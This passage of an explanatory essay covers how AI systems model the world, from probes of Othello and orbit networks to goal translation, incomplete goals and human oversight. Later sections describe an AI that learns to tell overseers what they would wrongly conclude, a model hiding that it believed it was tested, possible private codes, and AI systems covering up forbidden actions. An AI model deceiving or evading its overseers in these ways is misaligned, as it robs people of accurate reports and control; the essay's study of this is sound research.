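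The result is weak evidence against nonlinear networks in general. The networks had at most four layers, but training worked backwards through ten imagined steps at a time, which is like training a network of up to 40 layers. Lewandowski and colleagues say this can make training unstable, which may explain part of the difference.

### Language-model agents

As of late 2026, most AI agents built on language models have weights that are set in training and don't change while the agent works. What the agent learns on the job has to go into its context, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once, or into storage outside the model. When a long task fills the context, the agent can replace the record of its earlier work with a summary. It can also write notes to files and search them later, a form of retrieval. In their workshop call for papers, *RL in Big Worlds*, Levandowski, D'Eramo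 and colleagues (2026) hope that research on big worlds will one day let models learn while in use.

These agents already learn in use under Kumar and colleagues' definition, because it counts everything an agent carries forward as part of its state. A language-model agent's state includes its context and notes as well as its weights. The example of the drifting quantity implies that fixed weights are best used for things that hardly change, such as grammar and arithmetic, while context and notes are better for things like the state of a half-finished project or this week's prices.

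Developers can also replace the weights from time to time. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that predicts electricity prices. Every month, its developers train a new network on the previous twelve months of data. Practical systems often work this way. But each new network starts from scratch, which wastes the computation that went into the old one, and it can't learn anything that takes more than a year of data to discover.

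#### Missing information and unused information

The same work divides an agent's prediction error into two parts. Informational error comes from what the agent's state has lost, and inferential error comes from poor use of what the state still contains. A larger context can reduce informational error by keeping more of the record, but it does not by itself reduce inferential error, so a model may still fail to use the right sentence when it is in the context.

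A developer could estimate how much a summary hurts an agent by having it continue a task once from the summary and once from the full record. If the agent does better with the full record, the summary left out something useful. If it does equally badly with both, either the record didn't contain what the agent needed or the agent failed to use it. The comparison can miss some losses, because an agent that handles long texts badly may do better with a summary that omits something important.

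An agent can lose more detail each time it summarises its own summaries. Suppose each new summary has a 95% chance of keeping a particular detail, such as a user's request not to alter a certain file. The detail has about a 60% chance of surviving ten summaries and about an 8% chance of surviving 50. If the agent instead writes the request in a separate note, and has a 90% chance of finding the note when it matters, that chance stays the same however often the agent summarises, so the note is more reliable from the third summary onwards.

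Storage outside the model can grow almost without limit, but the more notes an agent has, the more work it has to do to find the right one. If it has 10,000 notes and time to read 20 before each decision, each decision can draw on only those 20 and whatever the agent used to select them. A limit on computation therefore acts as a limit on memory. The agent also has to know what to search for. A note recording the request about the file won't help if nothing in the present task reminds the agent to look for such requests.

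An agent needn't carry information that it can easily get again. The formal definition of forgetting leaves out anything that later observations will supply before the agent needs it. A programming agent can drop the text of a file from its context if it remembers that the file exists and reopens it before editing it. It will then also see any changes other people have made, whereas a note about the file's contents could be out of date. The agent does need to keep the user's request, because it may never see it again.

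## What trained AI systems model and what they leave out

The theorem of Richens and colleagues does not settle what information a trained network stores or how the network uses it. Researchers study these questions by reading the network's internal activity, changing that activity, or training the network on a related task. The results often seem to disagree, partly because these methods test different things.

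### Probes, interventions and transfer tests

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass from one layer to the next. A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict some fact about the world from these numbers. For example, they might record a delivery robot's activations in 1,000 situations, note whether a certain door was open in each, train a probe on 800 of them and test it on the other 200. If the probe's test predictions are accurate, the activations contain information about the door. A linear probe only multiplies the activations by fixed weights and adds up the results, so it can do little computation of its own. A more complicated probe might compute the answer from other information in the activations, even if the network never does.

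The activations can also contain information that doesn't affect what the robot does. To test whether the robot uses the information, researchers can alter the activations until the probe reads "shut" instead of "open", then check whether the robot takes another route. If it does, the altered activity helps control the robot's behaviour.

In a transfer test, researchers fine-tune the network, or train it a little further, on a few examples of a new task that depends on the same facts, then test it on other cases. A network that represents each door should soon learn to count the open ones. This test works even if nobody knows where the network stores anything, but researchers have to decide beforehand which world model to test for. A poor result may also come from the fine-tuning method, so they need to check that some other learner can succeed with the same data.

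### Game boards inside networks

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In 2023, Kenneth Li's team trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models), to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The network never saw a board or the rules, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that probes could recover the board from its activations. When the team edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

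Those probes were nonlinear, but Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that they could also use linear probes if they labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. These labels suit the network's task because the same rule for legal moves then applies to both players. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its model of the board, then using that model to find legal moves.

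*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether cruder information could explain the probes' success. Its strongest baseline used facts such as whether anyone had played on a square, who did and how long ago, but not which discs had changed colour. A linear probe was right about 98.6% of squares with the relative labels, compared with 74.5% with black and white labels. With the relative labels, it closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. This is good evidence that the network tracks the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) also found very similar board features in seven language models trained on the game.

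Othello-GPT learned from random legal games, and the choice of games matters. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work on a version trained on championship games. That version could predict a move after one opening but reject the same move after another opening that led to the same board.

Results from chess are less favourable. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks on lists of chess moves, then had an adversary play legal moves against them to provoke an illegal reply. Every network could be made to reply illegally. For networks trained in the ordinary way on random games, increasing the number of games from 500,000 to 10 million reduced the success rate of a randomly moving opponent from 95% to 67%. But an adversary that chose the moves most likely to cause an error still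 succeeded 97% of the time. Ordinary tests can therefore make a network seem to know the rules much better than it does.

Another adversary chose moves that made a probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. These moves should have caused many errors if the networks relied on the board that the probe read, but in all 12 networks trained on random games, they caused fewer errors than random moves did. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks, the board read by the probe has no causal role in choosing the next move. A probe can therefore read a board that the network doesn't use, although Othello-GPT apparently did use its board.

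### Belief states

The moves so far determine an Othello board, but most agents are unsure of the state of their world and need a belief state. Suppose a machine prints a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats this forever. Someone who starts watching at an unknown point and sees a 1 should assign a probability of 2/3 that it is the fixed 1 and 1/3 that it is the random bit. If another 1 follows, they can be sure that the second 1 was the random bit and that a 0 comes next.

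Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on the output of machines with hidden states. A belief about which of three states a machine is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For one machine, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle, and the researchers used a linear probe to recover the same fractal from the network's activations. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It disappeared when the researchers paired the activations with the wrong beliefs, so it was not simply an artifact of fitting the probe to the expected shape.

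In another machine, some belief states give the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts for later ones. Distances between belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's activations, whereas distances between next-symbol forecasts explained 31%. The network had therefore kept distinctions that matter for later predictions but not for the next one. These machines had only three to five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network used its belief states. They expected that representing beliefs about something like language would take more dimensions than a network has, so the network would have to compress them.

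Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found one form of this compression in networks trained on data from five hidden processes running side by side, with each combination of outputs shown as a single symbol. A complete joint belief about the five processes takes 242 numbers, but separate beliefs about each take only 10 in total. The networks settled on about 10 dimensions, and larger networks with room for all 242 behaved similarly. When the processes depended on one another in ways that separate beliefs could not capture, the networks still learned the separate beliefs first and added further dimensions only gradually. They therefore spent part of their training with a much smaller, somewhat less accurate model, even when they had room for a better one.

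Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to real language. A language model wrote ordinary text while a hidden setting biased its choice of words in one of eight directions. The eight settings formed a ring, and after each word or part of a word the setting had a 5% chance of moving to a neighbouring one. A new network was then trained only on this text, and a probe of its activations identified the current setting 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance and 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the whole process.

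A network trained on text in which the setting could jump anywhere reached about 52% on the same test, so most of the probe's success came from recognising the settings rather than from information about how they change. The networks differed more clearly in how they arranged the settings. Of the 2,520 ways to order eight settings on a ring, the true order fitted the first network's activations best. In the comparison networks, it fitted no better than a typical order.

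There is less evidence from ordinary language models. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that might encode a belief, and selected 13 candidates. In five of them, the supposed belief predicted the model's next word better than any single feature did. Only one of those five also responded well to intervention, and it seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that language models' beliefs about numerical data can lie on curved surfaces, which linear methods describe badly.

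### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

The astronomer Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between the sun and the planet, which depends on their masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the distance $r$ between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be, but Newton's law also applies to problems unrelated to orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

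Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. For planets it had never seen, its squared error in predicting the next step was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that each planet stays where it is. They then fine-tuned the network to predict forces. For our own solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples, and three of the five formulas didn't include distance at all. The same program found Newton's law every time when it was applied to the predictions of a simple learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

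This result may arise partly because a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so a network that only predicts orbits can ignore it. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with masses drawn from the same range, and again found no sign of Newton's law.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an arbitrary label, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, so it couldn't measure distances or apply a law that depends on them. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

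Even then, what the network learned depended on how many earlier positions it was given. With 100, a linear probe explained 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's shape but only about 90% of the variation in the forces. With just the last two, it explained 99.9% for the forces and about 90% for the ellipse. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. However, Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the transfer test, and their simulations had a single sun with a fixed pull. They showed that a transformer can represent forces, but not that it would apply them to a new task.

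### A failure or an economical model?

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the networks that fitted ellipses also predicted orbits more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two points. The ellipse is the better model for a small agent that only has to predict undisturbed orbits, but it becomes useless if a spacecraft fires its engine or another star passes by. This defence of ellipses covers only part of what Vafa and colleagues found, since their network had a poor map of space and may not have learned neat ellipses either.

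The Othello results fit the economical explanation better. Networks fine-tuned to draw the board often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. On a scale where 1 means telling boards apart perfectly, a transformer scored 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves and 0.46 for pairs with the same ones. A network that has to predict legal moves benefits most from tracking the differences that change those moves. It can't safely ignore the others, because two boards with the same legal moves now may have different ones later.

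This is consistent with the probes that recovered nearly the whole board, because a probe can find information that the network stores but doesn't rely on when it learns a new task from 100 examples. The earlier training still helped with new tasks. After fine-tuning to identify which colour had more discs, a transformer already trained to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch.

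The orbit network did its training task very well. Vafa and colleagues count it as a failure because they were testing it as a foundation model, which people train once and then adapt to many tasks. The criticism is fair by that standard, because success at one kind of prediction is weak evidence that a network has learned what its next task will require.

### World models built for agents

Some agents have a component that predicts what will happen, so researchers can test this world model directly instead of having to search for one. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three such systems on simple tasks, such as swinging up a pole attached to a cart. They had each model predict its own internal states several steps ahead, then compared the predictions with the states it computed from what really happened. A perfect match scores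 100%.

One of the systems, TD-MPC2, scored 97.4% over ten steps when it received exact positions and velocities. With camera images it scored only 29.6%, but it could still swing up the pole. The researchers then removed the parts that estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with the predictions alone. Performance fell sharply on this task and another that used images, so those parts had been making up for a bad model. LeWM, which learns only to predict, scored 96.7% from images but mostly failed to swing up the pole, which requires planning much further ahead.

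Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a model "faithful" if it keeps the entire state of the environment and predicts how that state changes, so that it could serve any task that depends on the state. By this definition, a robot's model that omits a paper cup is unfaithful, however well the robot works. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, instead defines a world model as a compression of how the physical world changes, built with finite computing resources. The model should keep the causes and constraints needed for reasoning and control, and discard irrelevant variation in lighting, texture and viewpoint. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* likewise says different models may represent different parts of the world, depending on what helps with prediction and decisions.

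A definition of a world model suits an embedded agent in a large world only if it allows the model to omit details. The designer must then decide which details each task needs.

Language models can also serve as world models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen Team, presents two models that predict what an agent will see next from the record of its work and its latest action. They learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven kinds of environment, including command-line terminals, search engines, web pages and Android phones. For phones and web pages, they predict a text description of the screen's contents instead of an image, so the designers decided in advance to leave out the pixels.

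A designer can use such a model to train other agents in situations that are hard to arrange. For example, one instruction describes a computer with two gigabytes of free disk space, on which a large software package should download normally and then fail to install. The Qwen Team reports that agents trained in both simulated and real environments did better than those trained only in real ones. Teaching a model to predict its environment before training it to act also improved its results on seven benchmarks.

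A simulator used for training only has to be plausible. If an agent opens a file that nobody has described to the simulator, the simulator can generate suitable contents and the agent can still learn from them. But an agent deciding whether to delete a real file needs to know that the predicted contents are a guess.

### Whether systems know where their knowledge stops

Belief states show that a network can represent uncertainty about which of several familiar situations it is in, but not that it can recognise when none of them fits. The coin learner with two false hypotheses calculated its belief state perfectly, yet it was often almost certain that one of them was true. The belief-state experiments tested networks only on the kinds of process they had trained on, so they don't show how the networks would respond to a new kind.

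A system may also fail to use knowledge it has. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force on it at 10 of them, without saying that these 10 numbers were forces. Most of their answers for the other moments were poor. Models like these can recite Newton's law, so presumably they didn't recognise that it applied. The instructions required a number for every moment, so the test can't show whether the models would have admitted they didn't know.

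Cao and colleagues found that linear probes on Othello-GPT's activations could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and could also tell whether an illegal move used an occupied square, trapped no discs or was out of turn. They then tried a method that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next and compares this with the usual shift in legal games. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, the method scored the illegal one higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version that first separated the activations into simpler features reached about 75%.

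The method also uses the moves that follow, so it can identify an illegal move only afterwards. An agent can also be wrong when its input breaks no rules. Balogh and Jelasity's adversaries played only legal chess moves, so a detector of illegal moves would have detected nothing until the network had made its mistake.

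## What coarse models mean for an AI system's goals and for human oversight

A designer has to state an AI system's goal in terms of some model of the world. Goals such as "deliver the parcel" or "keep the room at 20 degrees" refer to parcels, rooms and temperatures, which appear in coarse models but may be absent from a more accurate one. The people who check the system's work also rely on coarse models, so they may not notice when it pursues the wrong goal.

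### When the model changes but the goal does not

An ontology is the set of kinds of things a world model is built from, such as atoms, chairs or people. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms. The agent's predictions improve, but it can no longer tell which outcomes it wants. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

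AIXI never faces such a crisis, because its goal refers only to rewards received through a fixed channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world. The reward signal only stands in for those changes, so an agent may learn to manipulate it.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal instead. Let $O_0$ be the old model, $O_1$ the new one, and $U$ the value of each state in the old model. A translation $\phi$ gives, for each new state $s$, the probability that it corresponds to each old state $t$. The value of a new state is then

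$$U_1(s) = \sum_{t \in O_0} \phi(t \mid s)\, U(t)$$

To find $\phi$, a program searches for a pair of translations between the old and new models, one in each direction, that let either model replace the other. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts an action's effect there, and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as predicting the effect directly in the new model. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

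In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best translation from ten runs of the program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and divided the new corridor's center cell about equally between the two old middle cells. The agent therefore still goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

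Other goals are less clear. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, the same translation would give the fourth of the five cells a value of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. The agent would go to the fourth cell, which is one step from the right end, like the old target. But the old target was also two steps from the left end, and someone who cared about that would want the middle cell. We can't tell from the models which description the designer had in mind.

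The same thing happens when one kind of object turns out to be two. Suppose a robot's goal is to buy as many kilograms of jade as it can for a carver. It then learns that jade is two similar-looking minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and that its money will buy either 6 kilograms of jadeite or 10 of nephrite. If its old model treated both as jade, de Blanc's translation gives both full value, and the robot buys the nephrite. If only jadeite counts, the nephrite is worth nothing. Nephrite is the better purchase only if a kilogram of it is worth more than 0.6 kilograms of jadeite, and the robot can't learn that from mineralogy because it depends on what the carver wants the stone for.

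The robot could keep both translations and treat the difference as uncertainty about its goal. If it thinks them equally likely, the nephrite is worth 5 kilograms of jade on average and the jadeite 6, so it should buy the jadeite. But if it asks the carver first, it will get 10 or 6 with equal probability, an average of 8, so asking is worth up to 2 kilograms of jade.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

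### What human values refer to

The carver also has a world model, which may be no better than the robot's old one. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that people value things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, rather than the raw data from their eyes and ears. In statistical terms, human values are a function of latent variables in human world models. People also want these things to be real. Someone who wants a missing friend to be happy wants the friend to actually be happy, not just to believe it, even though they may never find out.

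Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. If a genocide is happening out of sight, the person will rank that world as highly as a peaceful one. If the pictures include news broadcasts of mass graves, they will rank it low. The AI may conclude that the person objects to news about killings, and so it may prefer worlds in which killings stay hidden.

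Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't solve this. People can't work out all of an action's consequences, and their world models may predict some of them wrongly. Their models may not even be able to represent the action, just as a premodern person's model could not have represented genetic engineering.

An AI trying to help a person can therefore either use that person's world model and inherit its mistakes, or use a better model in which the things the person values may not appear. Some of those things have no counterpart anywhere, and Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Others, such as trees, clearly do, since even an alien could notice that examining one tree gives information about other trees. The theorem about natural latents guarantees a translation only between agents that make the same predictions, and a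 person and a much better predictor will often make different ones.

### What an incomplete goal leaves out

Even a goal that uses the right objects may include only some of what people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when an agent pursues such a goal without limit. In one example, the designers of a system that recommends posts care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only the sum of revenue and quality.

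True utility is the sum of all four attributes, and limits on users' attention and screen space keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The system starts with high diversity and well-being. With a starting point chosen for easy arithmetic, it might go through these stages:

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Stated goal | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
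| Part way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, pursuing the incomplete goal helps, because revenue and quality start so low that raising them is worth some loss of diversity and well-being. After the second stage, each further gain in revenue and quality is smaller than the loss in the omitted attributes. In this example, the damage stops when those attributes reach zero, because pushing them lower would free up no more attention or space.

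In other cases there is no such limit. Suppose an agent can trade speed $a$ against care $b$, with $a + b \le 0$, and people's utility is $-e^{-a} - e^{-b}$. Each extra unit of speed then adds less utility than the last, while each further unit of care lost removes more. If the agent's goal includes only speed, it will give up care to gain speed, and utility will fall from −2 when both are zero to about −20 when speed is 3 and about −22,000 when speed is 10.

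Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version. Let $s$ list the attributes of the world, let $U(s)$ be people's utility, and let $C(s) \le 0$ describe the states that are physically possible. The main condition is that for every level $u$, the set

$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u\,\}$$

is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. Under this condition, whichever attributes the designers include, an agent that pursues the incomplete goal to its limit will eventually bring utility below $u$, provided that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. The condition is also necessary. Without it, there is some incomplete goal that an agent can pursue to the limit while utility keeps returning to $u$ or above.

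The result holds however the agent searches for improvements, but it requires the agent to push the goal as far as it will go, the goal to stay fixed, and every attribute to compete for the same limited resources. A delivery robot gains nothing by changing the colour of a lamp that doesn't affect its work, so leaving the colour out of its goal is harmless. Leaving out an attribute is also tolerable if its worst possible value is not very bad, or if the agent stops early.

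Leaving the paper cup out of the robot's goal is different from leaving it out of the robot's world model. A robot with no cup in its model may crush the cup by accident, while a robot that models the cup but has a goal that doesn't mention it will crush the cup whenever that saves time. More capacity would help the first robot but could make the second more destructive, since it would find more ways to save time by damaging things its goal leaves out.

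One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to make the agent leave unchanged every attribute omitted from its stated goal, so that any gain in that goal is a real gain. But an agent can't deliberately keep something unchanged if its world model doesn't include it, and they accept that this remedy is difficult when the list of attributes is large and unknown.

The other remedy is for people to revise the goal as the agent works. At each review they include the attributes with the highest "sensitivity", which is the utility gained per unit of resources:

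$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

In the recommendation example this equals $1/(2s_i)$. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and quality and about 0.07 for the other two, so the designers' original goal was the right one at that stage. At the second stage it is 0.1 for all four, and the designers should stop. The best division of bits among the objects in the lobby followed the same rule.

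This works only if the agent doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react. If the agent might destroy much diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. The agent must also not interfere with people's attempts to revise its goal. With both remedies, the process reaches the best possible state, but each is hard to put into practice.

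Omission is only one way to get a goal wrong. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes goals that give the right things the wrong weights, goals that measure the right concept in the wrong terms, and goals that cover too small an area. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses goals that reward a step towards the real aim. Suppose each delivery is worth 1,000 to a robot's owner, each minute at the charger loses the owner 1, and the robot can make only one delivery every 100 minutes. If the designer also gives the robot 50 points for every minute at the charger, staying there earns more than deliveries alone, which would average only 10 a minute. The robot will stay at the charger forever, and the owner will lose 1 a minute.

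### Not noticing and not caring

Designers who can't write down a complete goal may want the AI to learn one from what people do. The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, normally assumes that the person acts almost perfectly on a complete and accurate model of the task. But people sometimes act against their own interests because they haven't noticed something.

Suppose a cleaning robot sees someone walk past a cup on the floor. It initially thinks there is a 90% chance that she cares about tidiness, in which case she would pick up 95% of the cups she noticed. If the robot assumes that she notices everything, the chance that she cares falls to 31%. If it allows a 50% chance that she didn't see the cup, the chance falls only to 83%. A robot that makes the first assumption will soon wrongly conclude that most busy people don't care about tidiness.

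Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, try to infer from people's actions what they tend to overlook. They start from value-guided construal, in which a planner weighs the usefulness of representing an object against the effort. They then add a habit of attending to or ignoring certain things. The probability of a construal $C$ in a situation $s$ is

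$$P(C \mid s) \;\propto\; e^{\,\text{VOR}(s,C) \,+\, \sum_i \lambda_i n_i(C)}$$

where $\text{VOR}$ is the value of the construal, $n_i(C)$ is the number of objects of type $i$ in it, and $\lambda_i$ is the strength of the habit for that type. If $\lambda$ for ice is −10, a driver is likely to represent a patch of ice only when doing so improves the result by more than about 10.

They tested this in a simple driving game. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, hitting a traffic cone lost 10, and hitting a parked car lost 100 and ended the game. On ice, the car slipped sideways with a probability of 0.4. One scene had two patches of ice, and the best plan avoided both. A driver with a moderate habit of ignoring ice ($\lambda = -10$) drove over the first patch but avoided the second, where slipping could mean hitting a parked car. A driver with a strong habit ($\lambda = -100$) drove over both.

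Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a liking for ice could explain an inattentive driver's behaviour as well as inattention does. They simulated 100 drives by such a driver and gave an inverse reinforcement learning method the true rewards. The method could add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust how randomly the driver acted and how much the driver cared about the future. The inattentive driver had crossed two patches of ice between the cones about equally often. The inferred driver crossed the first and mostly avoided the second, behaved more randomly, and sometimes failed to reach the goal. In this scene, then, not noticing the ice and liking it produced visibly different behaviour.

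The new method could recover many of the habits. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits and estimated each driver's habits from 125 drives. The estimates were good for ice and cones but worse for parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so bad that even drivers with a habit of ignoring them usually paid attention, so their behaviour showed little sign of the habit.

A second set of experiments used ten real road scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, chosen because the cars had to yield, merge or change lanes. A trained network drove one car while the others repeated their recorded movements. To imitate inattention, the researchers hid all but one of the other vehicles from the network. In one motorway scene, the network drove around the vehicle ahead when only that vehicle was visible, much as it did when all of them were. When only a vehicle behind was visible,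 it drove straight towards its goal and crashed. The researchers then simulated 215 drivers with different habits about which vehicles to watch, and reliably inferred each driver's habits from about 12 minutes of driving.

These results show that the calculation is possible in realistic traffic, but not that it works on people. All the drivers were simulated, and the method assumed the same model of attention that was used to generate their behaviour. It also assumed that the drivers' rewards were known and that each driver's construal stayed fixed for a whole drive. An AI that learns people's values would have to infer both what they want and what they notice. It could learn more by pointing things out. For example, if the woman goes back for the cup after the robot mentions it, she probably hadn't seen it.

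Even then, some values would remain hidden. Wentworth points out that people may care about the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect, so no record of those choices can reveal how much they care.

### Overseers with simplified models

The people who oversee an AI system are also embedded agents, and they have to judge the system through a much simpler model of it. Even Qwen3-32B, a fairly small language model by current standards, has about 32 billion parameters, which would take about 1,000 years to read at one per second.

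Overseers could ask the system what it knows. Suppose an AI guards a lobby, and its world model includes that someone has taped a photograph of a closed door over the camera. A human guard sees a closed door on the screen and asks the AI whether the door is shut. The problem of training the AI to answer with what it knows is called eliciting latent knowledge. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described it in 2021.

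The AI could learn to translate its own model into the guard's terms and reply that the door is open, or it could learn to predict what the guard would conclude from the screen and reply that the door is shut. Suppose the guard grades 1,000 practice answers and the camera has fooled him in 10 of those cases. An AI that translates gets 990 marks, and one that predicts the guard's conclusion gets 1,000. The trainer can remove only the misleading cases that someone has discovered, and even removing all 10 would only make the two scores equal.

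This is de Blanc's problem, but with two agents. The AI has the new ontology and the guard has the old one, so an honest answer requires translating from the AI's ontology to the guard's. The guard can't check the translation by comparing it with his own beliefs, because the translation is most useful when those beliefs are wrong.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool for examining a language model without asking it anything. One copy of the model learns to describe the model's activations in words, and another learns to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both copies according to how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the researchers found cases in which the model believed it was being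 tested but didn't say so. They confirmed findings from the audit with other methods.

No human grades these descriptions, so training doesn't favour the ones that people already believe, but it also doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, in which sentences read naturally but mean something else to the copy that rebuilds the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, but they still check important findings independently.

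Such checks matter because an explanation can look convincing even when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found "activity" related to the people's emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that several common methods, including probes, can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend treating each explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives.

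### Giving up on a complete account

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to understand neural networks completely, by dividing them into meaningful components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving practical. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a main defence.

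The change came partly because overseers are losing another source of information, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer and that people can read for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a system was "thinking" at the time. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, when it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would work on problems it could solve directly instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

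A partial account may be enough if it covers whatever would change the overseer's decision. An overseer deciding whether to stop an AI agent needs to know if the agent is deceiving its user, but not how it conjugates French verbs. But the overseer has to know in advance which dangers to look for, just as the delivery robot had to know that the cup might matter.

Even a good monitor's alarms may need a second check. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, it will catch about 90 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real, so a person or another system has to separate the real alarms from the false ones.

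Some researchers think a complete account may be possible. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B examined each neuron's positive and negative directions separately. About 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata also trained versions of an image network across a 300-fold range of sizes. A single neuron in the smaller versions might respond to many kinds of car, while separate neurons in the larger ones responded to particular kinds. If this is right, networks short of capacity use coarser concepts instead of tangled ones, which would make an overseer's work much easier. However, the percentages depend on what counts as one job, and a list of what each neuron does falls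 far short of explaining how billions of connections produce a decision.

### Has the theory helped?

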